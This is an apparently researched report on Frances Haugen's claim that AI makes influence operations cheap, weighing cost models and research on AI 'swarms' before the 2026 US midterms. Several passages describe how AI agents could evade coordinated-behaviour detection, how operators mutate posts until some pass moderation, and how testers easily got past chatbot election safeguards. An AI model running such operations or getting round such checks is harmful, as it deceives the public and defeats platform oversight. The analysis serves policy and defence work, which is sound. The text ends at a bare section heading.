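# Frances Haugen's claim that AI makes influence operations cheap, and the 2026 US midterms

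## What Frances Haugen said and who she is

Frances Haugen is a former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021 and gave them to The Wall Street Journal. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections on 3 November, The Guardian reported her claim that AI lets people run high-quality information operations very cheaply. She said they can get round a platform's rules by repeatedly making small changes to a post until some versions get through.

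Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Haugen in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer it published the day before the vote. She said people can now run an influence operation with "quality that was impossible in 2016" and do it for "super, super cheap". Because they can keep tweaking the post each time they make one, she said, "some of them are going to get through".

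Xinhua gives no place or date for these remarks. Just before quoting Haugen, its explainer describes AI-made political advertisements, such as one in which a Republican candidate for governor embraces Hillary Clinton. These differ from the information operations Haugen was talking about. Such an advertisement may be dishonest, but someone bought it as an advertisement, whereas information operations usually work only as long as the audience does not know who is behind them.

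### Influence operations, personas and moderation

An influence operation, which Haugen calls an "information operation", is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or talks about. Persuasion is often not the aim. In their introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with two Clemson University professors who track such campaigns, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russia's operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change the subject of conversation. An operator with that aim needs a story that people will repeat, if only to mock or deny it, and it is not obvious that such a story has to be well made.

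Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Influence operations can use it to create personas, which are invented identities, each with a name, a picture and some personal history, that operators use to post or publish. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had used ChatGPT to make up the reporters and write the stories, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Without such a tool, someone with good English would have had to write all the stories. Haugen has this kind of saving in mind, although in this case the operatives had to fool editors rather than get past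 a platform's filter.

The filter she was referring to is content moderation, a platform's work of finding posts that break its rules and then removing them, labelling them or showing them to fewer people. Large platforms leave most of the first pass to classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a rule. Human reviewers look at a fraction of the rest. Both miss some posts that break the rules and flag some that don't. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McSherry (2026) treats it as common knowledge that perfect moderation at scale is impossible, and few people who have worked on the problem would disagree. A platform that makes its classifiers stricter will catch more of an operator's altered posts but also delete more of what ordinary users write.

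Even perfectly accurate moderation would leave up many false or slanted political posts, because they break no platform rule. An operator who sticks to those posts doesn't need the trick Haugen describes. The trick matters for posts that a platform forbids, such as one giving a false voting date, and for posts that resemble something the platform has already taken down.

### Why she compares with 2016

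Americans who discuss online interference tend to compare it with interference in the 2016 presidential election. During that campaign the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts under false American identities. It had an office and paid staff who wrote the posts themselves. Facebook disclosed the operation in 2017. Over the next few years Facebook built up teams to protect elections on its platforms, and Haugen later joined one of those teams.

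Other people who worked at Facebook also see 2016 as both the original failure and the reason their jobs existed. *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a memoir that Harbath, a former Facebook executive, published in October 2026. The memoir covers the 2016 election, the scandal over Cambridge Analytica (a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users) and the eventual dismantling of the company's integrity teams.

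The year 2016 is also a convenient baseline for a claim about AI, because influence operators had almost no AI to use then. No program could write a convincing paragraph about an American political dispute on request, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022.

### What the claim amounts to

Haugen's remarks contain three assertions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

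1. An influence operation costs far less to run than it did in 2016.
2. Operators can now reach a quality that was out of reach in 2016.
3. Small changes to a post get some versions of it past moderation.

Whether Haugen's claim about cost is true depends on which costs are counted. Besides writing content, an operation has to obtain accounts that look real, keep them running and find them an audience, and it is less clear that generative AI makes those things cheap. An operation could spend almost nothing on writing and still be expensive.

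Haugen's description of the quality as "impossible in 2016" could mean impossible at any price or impossible at a low one. If she meant at any price, she is close to right about cloned voices and fake video of real politicians, but probably wrong about text, since a government could have hired good native writers to produce flawless posts in 2016. If she meant at a low price, her point about quality is part of her point about cost. She probably meant a low price, since she mentions quality and cost together. We could still test whether cheap AI-written propaganda is as good as the expensive human kind.

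In its weakest form, the claim about moderation is almost impossible to deny. Filters are imperfect, so anyone who tries often enough will get something through. People could do this by hand in 2016, and Haugen's sentence does not mention AI, but software now makes each new version nearly free. The claim has much force only if altered versions survive noticeably more often than plain copies of the same post, and if the survivors reach real people before the platform finds the accounts behind them. A platform can look for those accounts by their behaviour, without reading their posts.

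Haugen gave no figure for what an influence operation cost in 2016 or costs now, and she named no operation as an example. She said only that "some" altered posts get through, not how many. She also did not say that any of this would change votes or predict the election's result, though a reader could easily take her words that way because Xinhua's explainer is about an election.

### Her work at Facebook and the 2021 disclosures

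Haugen comes from Iowa and has a degree in computer engineering and a master's in business from Harvard (Fortune, 2021). She moved to Silicon Valley in 2006 for a job at Google and later worked as an engineer at Yelp and Pinterest, according to *Facebook whistleblower*, Connor's October 2026 profile in the British magazine Prospect. In 2019 she joined Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which the company had set up to fight misinformation around elections.

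Haugen was lead product manager for Civic Misinformation and later worked on Counter-Espionage, according to her written evidence to the US Senate, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021). She wrote that she took the job because someone close to her had become radicalised online. News reports variously describe her as a data engineer, a data scientist and a project manager, but her own account is the better source. A product manager decides what a team should build and in what order, and usually leaves building classifiers to others.

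Haugen told WBUR (2023) that within a couple of months of starting work on misinformation at Facebook, she saw that she couldn't reach her goal, because the company counted nothing as false until an outside fact-checker had checked it. Facebook then dissolved the Civic Integrity team after the 2020 election, and she left in 2021.

Before leaving, she photographed internal documents one by one and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, according to *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026). WBUR reports 22,000 pages, while *‘We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents’* (Pascual, 2026) reports 21,000 documents, presumably a different count of the same material. The Journal began publishing the "Facebook Files" series in September 2021. It mainly covered the company's own research on teenagers' mental health and the way its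 ranking algorithms favoured inflammatory posts, and foreign influence operations were not a central subject.

Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* at the start of October 2021. By then, Fortune noted, she had filed at least eight complaints with US securities regulators, alleging that Facebook had withheld information about the risks of its network. On 5 October she testified before a Senate subcommittee. Most of the questions concerned children, but two of her answers bear on her 2026 claim. She said that Facebook had misled the public about how well its AI systems worked, according to *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), a note by the privacy group EPIC. She also said that the company consistently understaffed the teams that dealt with espionage, information operations and terrorism, and called this a national security issue,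 according to McFall's *Whistleblower says Facebook is a US 'national security issue'* (2021). She said she had seen the Iranian government use the platform to spy on other states.

Facebook answered the same day with a statement disputing "her characterization" of many issues, as quoted in WFXB's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies Before Senate Subcommittee*. Facebook never sued her. The company renamed itself Meta later that month. Haugen has since campaigned for laws that would make social media firms more transparent.

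### How far her experience reaches

Few people outside the platforms know as much as Haugen does about how one of them handles political falsehood internally. When she says that determined people get posts past moderation, she is describing weaknesses that it was her job to work on. Her complaint about fact-checkers closely fits her later claim. If a post counts as false only after a person has checked it, anyone who can produce posts faster than people can check them has the advantage, unless software can recognise reworded versions of the same story. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States, and has since done so.

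Her inside knowledge stops in 2021, though, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. She is unlikely to have dealt with an operation at Facebook that used anything like the language models of 2026, and she has not worked with Meta's current filters, some of which may use language models themselves. She is an informed outsider on what an operation costs to run today, and where other people's measurements of such costs disagree with her impression, the measurements should take precedence. Her jobs at Facebook also gave her no special insight into whether propaganda changes how people vote, which is a question for experiments and surveys, and to her credit she did not try to answer it in these remarks.

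She also has a cause to promote. That is no reason to disbelieve her, but campaigners speaking to reporters before an election tend to choose vivid phrases, such as "super, super cheap," over careful ones.

### The film and her earlier warnings

Haugen appeared often in the press that autumn because of *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's sequel to *The Social Network*, which opened on 9 October 2026 with Mikey Madison playing her. Haugen consulted on the film and told Cadwalladr that it is "inspired by" her story, not "based on" it. For instance, the film closely ties her disclosures to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but she came forward about nine months later.

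The interviews around the release add little precision to her claim, and cheap propaganda seems to have been a side topic for her in 2026. Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026), a summary of a conversation from 5 October, lists foreign influence operations among the topics but gives no cost or example. It emphasizes her preference for changing how platforms are designed over policing what people post. On 7 October she argued on public radio that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI (WKNO, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope*, 2026). In June she had told Pascual that the next big legal battle would be over the AI companions that minors talk to.

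Haugen had made the claim before. In June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, a reporter asked her by text message whether generative AI would make the problems of social media worse. She replied in Semafor's *10 Minute Text* that it would "pour gasoline" on them by making possible information operations "that look like real human beings". In late August 2024, ten weeks before that year's presidential election, she said in an interview at a California conference that AI "accelerates the ability to run really efficient influence operations", as reported in Security Boulevard's *Facebook Whistleblower Fears Election Abuse* (2024). She was also worried then about the people who counter such operations, because Meta had just closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to see which public posts were spreading on its platforms, and layoffs had shrunk its moderation teams.

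Over three years, her emphasis moved from how human the output looks to how efficient the operations are, and then to how much they cost. Only her 2026 remark about tweaking posts until some get through has no counterpart in her 2023 and 2024 statements. She had said the rest before the 2024 presidential election, so that election is as fair a test of her warning as the midterms.

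## Two views of what cheaper production changes

People who study influence operations disagree about warnings like Haugen's mainly because they disagree about what used to limit such operations. If the main obstacle was the expense of producing convincing material, AI has largely removed it, and many more operations should follow. But if the hard part was getting strangers to notice the material and trust it, AI has helped only with production, which was already easy.

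### Cost as the old limit

A state or a rich patron could pay for an operation on the scale of the Internet Research Agency's, but a small political group usually couldn't. On the first view, this expense happened to protect the public. It kept the number of operators small and limited each one to the languages its staff knew and the number of posts they could write in a day.

Without that expense, an operator who worked only in English can add Spanish for almost nothing. Jackson and Conroy (2024) warned in *Apocalypse later?*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that operations in minority languages may be harder to detect and answer than those in English. The operator can also rewrite one message for fifty different groups. Most importantly, he can afford to lose most of what he posts, which makes Haugen's trick workable. Human review doesn't get cheaper for the platform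 in the same way, because twice as many posts take its reviewers twice as many hours. Classifiers can handle the extra volume, so the argument depends on the altered posts that they miss or can't decide about.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, made a similar claim to reporters in August 2025. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), he said that operators could now "both develop and deliver" material with an efficiency, speed and scale never seen before. Sceptics accept that developing the material has become cheap, but they dispute the claim about delivery. Axios also described internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a China-based technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

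AI companies could in principle restore some of the old cost of influence operations by making their models refuse to help. Norden and Harris (2026) tested six popular models before the midterms for *The Second AI Election*, an analysis for the law and security journal Just Security, and found that users could easily get around their election safeguards. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article by Toluse Olorunnipa about similar tests, in which several chatbots produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Better safeguards would have a limited effect, though, because an operator refused by every commercial chatbot could still download and run an open model.

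### What a swarm adds to a supply of text

The most ambitious version of the first view appears in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which describes influence operations that software would both write and run. *Science* published the paper in January 2026. Its 22 authors include Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and several leading academic researchers on misinformation.

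They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) with five properties. The agents have lasting identities and memories. They work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. They need little human oversight, and they can operate across several platforms.

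An operator who has only a chatbot gets his text for free, but he still has to post it from accounts that look real, decide where and when to post, read the replies, and work out what to try next. In a swarm, software takes over those jobs one by one.

With AI agents, one person could run thousands of personas, with each agent reacting to its own surroundings and checking in with a central program from time to time. Agents can also map who talks to whom on a network, pick out the communities most likely to listen, and win followers there with messages suited to local beliefs. Platforms look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning fake or deceptive accounts that work together, largely by finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Agents with their own slang, pictures and posting hours are much harder to detect this way, which resembles Haugen's trick but applies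 to accounts instead of posts.

A swarm could also learn from its results. Schroeder and colleagues imagine it running millions of small comparisons between versions of a message and spreading the most effective ones faster than any human team could. The versions that got past a filter would also show which wording people respond to. Agents also don't tire or change jobs, so they could stay in a community for years and become familiar members.

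People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. When one operator runs a thousand accounts, readers who take them for unconnected people will think a thousand people share the same opinion. This false impression has been called a synthetic consensus. It is hard to moderate because none of the posts has to be false or break a rule.

The same paper lists other possible harms, including waves of tailored abuse against journalists and politicians, and "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with propaganda so that future language models learn from it. It describes these harms as dependent on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate content.

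Swarms are still mostly a forecast. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the components were improving quickly and becoming easier to get. They distinguish swarms from two simpler kinds of operation: AI-assisted content production and networks of invented personas that people manage centrally. The Iranian operation with its seven made-up reporters was one of these simpler kinds. Haugen probably also had a simpler kind in mind, since her remarks mention only making and altering posts.

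Researchers have begun to simulate whole influence campaigns. *IO Factory* (2026) describes an artificial social media platform on which AI operators post, feeds determine which posts are visible, and simulated civilians react to posts or share them. Its premise is that checking content is no longer enough. The paper also mentions "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts carry messages that a central operator has written with AI. A platform that looks for fake accounts would have trouble detecting this, because the accounts are genuine.

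### Haugen's remedies

Suppose the first view is right and removing posts one by one cannot keep up. A rough formula shows what remains to be done:

people reached ≈ versions posted × share that survive moderation × audience per surviving version

Cheap AI raises the number of posts an operator can make, while moderators try to reduce the share that survive. If an operator posts 100 versions and a tenth survive, ten are left. If he posts 10,000, the platform can let through only one in a thousand to keep the number at ten, and a filter that strict would also delete many innocent posts. The number of people who see each surviving post depends heavily on the platform's design, especially which posts it recommends and how easily users can share them.

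Haugen's preferred remedy acts on the third number. In her October 2026 conversation with Reason, she blamed design choices that reward virality, compulsive use and algorithmic recommendation, and said that changing the design can often reduce harm without censorship. The magazine's summary does not connect this with her remarks about cheap operations, but a limit on how fast posts can spread applies to every version of a message, however many there are, without anyone having to recognise it as propaganda.

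Such limits slow down true and urgent posts along with false ones, and a patient operator will study the new ranking and write for it. They do nothing about fabricated articles that reach readers through newspapers. Haugen's interviewer, Robby Soave, pressed her on whether platforms should be responsible at all for stopping users from organising around false beliefs. People who think platforms shouldn't be responsible will object to a design chosen for that purpose almost as much as to deleting posts.

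She also wants platforms to be more open about how they rank and recommend content. Only the company can observe the second and third numbers in the formula with any confidence. Her appeal for AI whistleblowers, which WKNO reported, would help address this gap, and in effect recommends what she did herself in 2021. AI companies also have information that outsiders lack, such as how often customers use a model for propaganda and how often its refusals fail. A whistleblower can reveal that a company knew of a problem and kept quiet, but that doesn't stop an operation while it is running. Supporting whistleblowers is therefore at best a way to find out which other measures are needed.

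The swarm paper proposes defences based on similar reasoning. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination between accounts rather than judge whether posts are true, to pay nothing for engagement that swarms generate, and to help break up the market for fake popularity sold by private firms. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of research groups and other organisations that would pool evidence, some of it from whistleblowers. They hope to make operations expensive again, but don't expect to prevent every one.

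### Attention as the scarce thing

The second view starts from the fact that false stories were plentiful and nearly free long before ChatGPT. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that a larger supply leads people to consume more misinformation only if they already wanted more than they could find, and they saw no sign of such unmet demand. Most internet users come across very little misinformation. A small, very active group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of it and can easily find as much as it wants.

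They add that a false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and people can look at only so many things in a day. An extra million posts therefore compete for attention with one another and with everything else online. In the formula above, the audience per surviving version would fall as the number of versions rose, and the total might hardly change.

The commentary is just as doubtful that better-quality fakes would matter much. Photoshop has allowed people to make convincing fakes for decades, yet many propagandists don't bother, perhaps because a polished image can look less authentic than a crude one. Reliable news also makes up far more of what people read than misinformation does. By the commentary's calculation, AI could tip the balance towards misinformation only if it increased the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content.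 That is a very demanding test, because an operation can do damage in one close race, or to one person's reputation, while reliable news remains dominant overall.

Two of the three authors, Simon and Altay, later applied the argument to elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they point out that there was already so much political advertising, with more than $15 billion spent on the 2024 US election cycle, that a few thousand more messages are easily lost. In a shorter version, *Generative AI and elections*, they describe attention as the "main bottleneck" and give trust nearly as much weight. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a flawless one from an unknown account, because people rely on the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the unknown account's video, but it can hardly give the account a similar reputation.

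They concede that cheaper production of high-quality material probably helps liars more than newsrooms, since newsrooms have reputations to lose. They also say AI-made falsehoods might have more effect where little other information is available. The 2023 commentary acknowledges that it relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, so it may be a poor guide to other places. The later paper by Schroeder and colleagues is about Mali and Ethiopia, where conflict and weak institutions could leave the public more exposed.

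The argument from scarcity works well against a flood of text but less well against a swarm of AI agents. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might one day pose as real people, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation. They set this aside as entirely speculative, which was reasonable at the time. But if agents can earn a following by spending a year in a community, AI will produce content as well as the trust and distribution that, according to the second view, it can't supply cheaply.

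Ordinary chatbots may also help operators win people's trust, because someone who would ignore a story from an unknown account may believe it when it comes from a familiar assistant. Brandt (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, pointed to AI tools from Google and Microsoft that repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about a Senate candidate.

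The two sides can draw opposite lessons from the Internet Research Agency. Schroeder and colleagues accept that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its Twitter content in 2016, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as a limit of human operators that AI might overcome. A sceptic would say that the Agency had plenty of posts but still failed to find an audience beyond a small group. The sceptic's reading needs fewer assumptions, though it offers little insight into operators who can do more than write posts.

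### The 78 deepfakes and the verdicts on 2024

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported finding no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

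For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, a US educational group, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. They argued that crude fakes work well enough because successful misinformation is aimed mostly at people who already agree with it. Like Simon and Altay, they regard distribution as the bottleneck.

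This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the deceptions people noticed in 2024, but weaker evidence about Haugen's claim. She is talking about making many versions. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake video, but a thousand different videos at that price would cost several hundred thousand dollars. The database also contains only incidents that somebody spotted and reported, so a network of dull AI-written accounts that nobody noticed would be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it may lack many entries, but note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covered a longer period, had only 133.

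The Alan Turing Institute in Britain also found no significant evidence at the time that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that AI had not driven two of the main falsehoods in the last weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

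Jackson and Conroy, writing shortly before that election, thought the risks from generative AI were "more akin to a cancer than a heart attack". The experts they consulted expected it to make existing threats more common and allow more people to carry them out. One doubted that AI was needed, since a hundred office workers in Russia or China could do the same job. That is true for Russia and China, but the worry also concerns operators who could never have hired a hundred people. Others thought that volume alone might matter in an emergency, when rumours spread faster than reporters can check them.

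These assessments are still evidence against the most dramatic predictions made before 2024. They are a less reliable guide to 2026, because most were written when AI agents could do little useful work unsupervised.

### A position between the two

Renée DiResta, who has studied online propaganda for many years, partly agrees with each side. According to the summary of her article *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), which the legal and security site Lawfare published on 5 October, generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains in question.

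Her opening examples extend the argument about cost beyond producing content. Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to write articles. Everyone in this debate already has savings on content such as articles in mind. But drafting doctrine used to require experienced staff, and Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates leave out that expense because they cover only the cost of finished fakes.

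Other evidence on quality is less favourable to the first view. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that the clearest gains from AI in the campaigns they reviewed were in speed and scale. They noted that researchers had expected AI to make operations more sophisticated, and they described the material as "AI slop" in the report's subtitle.

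*Generative Propaganda* (2025) instead attributes the limited use of deceptive deepfakes to the legal and reputational risks of hidden or hostile fakes, which often lead influencers and political consultants to make their use of AI obvious or to use it to promote someone. Social context largely determines whether the content catches on. If this account is right, both camps have put too much weight on the economics of production and distribution.

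DiResta's open question is about opinion, but the Russian campaigns that Jackson and Hendrix describe rarely try to change opinion. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content might harm public debate without changing how people vote, but they think this is unlikely because most people rely on a few trusted sources that have good reasons not to mislead them.

### Where the views part

Three measurements could settle much of this disagreement. The first is how far the total cost of an operation falls, not just the cost of writing. A lower total cost would let many new operators start, whereas cheaper writing alone would mostly help those who already have accounts and an audience. The second is whether altered versions of a post survive moderation more often than plain copies, which neither the swarm paper nor the review of 78 deepfakes tested. The third is whether more posts reach more people,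 and whether those people then think, talk or vote differently. The sceptics could concede the first two points to Haugen and still hold that the third determines how much anyone should worry.

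## How much AI lowers the cost of an operation

The most complete public financial records of an influence operation are those of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind the fake American social media accounts of 2016. US prosecutors obtained its budgets and described them in two court filings in 2018. The records date from before anyone could buy convincing AI-written text.

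### What the Russian operation spent

The first filing, an indictment that the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reprints in full, puts the agency's monthly budget in September 2016 at more than 73 million rubles, or over $1.25 million. The agency employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the "translator project", its department for American audiences.

Actual spending was a little lower than that monthly figure suggests. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's case for arresting the chief accountant, gives the totals from her records. These itemised expenses down to garbage disposal and showed spending of about 720 million rubles ($12 million) in 2016 and slightly more in 2017.

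Both figures cover all of Project Lakhta, not just interference in an American election. The programme also targeted people in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union. Holt wrote that only some of its activities were directed at the United States, and the filings don't give the American share. If the agency had between 400 and 600 employees, as later accounts say, and each cost about the same, the 80 on the American project would have cost roughly $1.6 million to $2.4 million a year. That could easily be too low, since their work also required American servers, advertisements and travel.

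Even the full amount was small for a state. The German Marshall Fund's *Target USA* listed low cost among the operation's striking features.

The two filings show what such an operation has to buy. In the table, the last column is a judgement about current AI tools.

| Item | In the Russian operation | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | "Specialists" posting as Americans in day and night shifts | Drafts cost almost nothing; checking them may not |
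| Translation | Staff who could write English | Almost free |
| Images and video | A graphics department and online videos | Much cheaper |
| Personas | Invented Americans, and some stolen identities | Cheaper to invent and keep consistent |
| Accounts | Hundreds of accounts, with a budget line for "developing" them | Registration costs about the same |
| Distribution | Advertisements, bloggers, paid activists | Little direct effect |
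| Other staff | Managers, analysts, technicians, accountants | Some savings, more if agents do the work |
| Concealment | Proxy servers, shell companies, about 14 bank accounts | Fewer language mistakes; money and network traces remain |

Between January and June 2018, the accountant recorded about $66,000 for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, less than one percent of a proposed budget of more than $10 million. Wages were a much larger expense. A 2014 press report put the agency's budget at $10 million and said half was to be paid in cash, probably as salaries for its 600 employees.

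AI would have saved the agency some money on research, since any current chatbot could supply in a minute the information its staff gathered about the United States. Two employees spent three weeks touring the country in 2014 to gather intelligence. In 2016, others posed as Americans to question a Texas activist, who told them to concentrate on "purple states" such as Colorado, Virginia and Florida. The agency also circulated lists of US holidays so that staff could post suitable content on those days.

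### A model of the savings on text

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what a propagandist would save by having a language model draft short social media posts. He knew of only one earlier public attempt to model such costs, and that one dealt mainly with deepfaked images and sound. His model has five quantities:

- *w* is a writer's hourly wage.
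- *L* is the number of posts a writer can produce in an hour, so a handwritten post costs *w/L*.
- *IC* is the cost of having the model generate one draft.
- *α* is how many times faster a person can prompt for and check drafts than write posts.
- *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

With a person checking every draft, the cost of one usable post is

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

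The formula divides by *p* because the operator pays for every draft, including those he throws away. AI saves money whenever the result is below *w/L*. Because *IC* is tiny compared with wages, this is roughly when *α* is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if checking is four times as fast as writing, more than one in four of the model's drafts must be usable for AI to save money.

Musser took wages and posting quotas from press reports on Russian operations. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a human-written post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. For *α* he had only studies of programmers using AI assistants, so he used a range of 2 to 10. He then ran the model on 10,000 random combinations of these values.

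On average, AI started to save money once 25 percent of its drafts were usable. With 75 percent usable, the operator's content costs fell by about two thirds, which would save $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with a wide 95 percent interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model would cut these costs by at most about 70 percent. A campaign of ten million posts is large but realistic. He estimated from Twitter's releases that the accounts linked to each of three countries, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, had together posted more than that by the end of 2021.

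### Who reads the drafts

In an invented example, a writer earns $10 an hour and produces five posts an hour, so each post costs $2.00. A model's draft costs a tenth of a cent, and checking it takes a fifth as long as writing a post (*α* = 5), which adds $0.40. If 75 percent of drafts are usable, each usable post costs ($0.40 + $0.001) / 0.75, or about $0.53. The table varies one assumption at a time.

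| Method | Cost per post | Cost of 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | $2.00 | $20,000 |
| A person checks every draft, 75% usable | $0.53 | $5,347 |
| The same, but drafts are free | $0.53 | $5,333 |
| The same as the second row, but every draft is usable | $0.40 | $4,010 |
| A person checks one draft in 20 and the rest go straight out | $0.02 | $210 |
| Nobody checks anything | $0.001 | $10 |

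Making the drafts free saves $14 on 10,000 posts. Making the model perfectly reliable saves about another $1,300. Dropping the human check saves more than $5,000, because nearly all the money in the second row pays the person who reads the drafts. In the last two rows, a quarter of the posts will be bad because nobody has removed the unusable drafts, but an operator who wants to flood a conversation may not care.

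In 2023 Musser thought that most operators would keep the human check, at least where the consistency and quality of the posts mattered. He made an exception for campaigns that only try to distract people. So AI saves some operators about 70 percent and others more than 99 percent, depending on how much a bad post would hurt them.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could make misuse expensive by watching for it and closing accounts. He assumed that an operator would lose between half an hour and two hours setting up again each time a company caught them. If operators had no other model to turn to, a company that caught one in ten outputs would remove any reason to use its model, while one that caught fewer than one in a thousand would have little effect on them.

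Open models, which anyone can download and run privately, limit how much monitoring can raise an operation's costs. If the best open model is 90 percent as reliable as the monitored one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of ten million posts, because beyond that point the operator would switch to the open model. Musser estimated that an operator who could bring an open model up to standard for $600 would prefer it for any campaign of more than about 130,000 posts, although he doubted that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. Some were already using ChatGPT so carelessly that they posted its refusals on Twitter. The Iranian operatives whom OpenAI stopped in October 2026 were also using ChatGPT, which suggests that convenience still matters a lot.

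### What has changed since 2023

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Musser counted 40 tokens for a post, which cost about a quarter of a cent on GPT-4, the most expensive model of the time. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's main models, costs 50 cents per million tokens of output on the company's autumn 2026 price list. That is two thousandths of a cent per post, or $200 for ten million posts. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model on the list, costs a hundred times as much, about what GPT-4 cost in 2023. Real bills would be higher, because instructions to the model and any reasoning it does before answering cost extra.

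The prices of cheap models are falling within months. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the output price of Luna's predecessor from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum.

Over a longer period, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In its most striking example, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

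The rate is fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. After two years, it drops to less than fivefold a year. It also varies with the test, and earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. These benchmarks all measure things like mathematics, science and chess, not the writing of believable political posts, which fairly weak models could already do in 2023.

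For an operator who has a person read every post, the entire fall in model prices since GPT-4 saves about a quarter of a cent per draft. The fall matters much more for the AI agents described by Schroeder and colleagues, which have to read far more than they write. If each of 1,000 agents reads 100,000 tokens of other people's posts a day, the reading costs $10 a day in total, or $3,650 a year, at Luna's input price of 10 cents per million tokens. With Astra it would cost $365,000 a year. A small political group might find the first sum but probably not the second, so the quality of the cheapest models matters for this kind of operation.

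Better models have also weakened the case for a human check, because they make fewer of the mistakes a checker looks for and a second model can do the checking for a fraction of a cent. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, including the two most capable available, on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Writing posts in bulk is easier than those tasks, but planning a campaign and noticing when it has gone wrong may not be.

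Speech has become cheap too. OpenAI charges 3.4 cents a minute for live translation, or about $2 an hour, and 5 cents a minute for a voice conversation, plus the cost of the underlying model. In 2016, an operator would have needed a person with the right language and accent for each call.

### Accounts, audiences and the limit on savings

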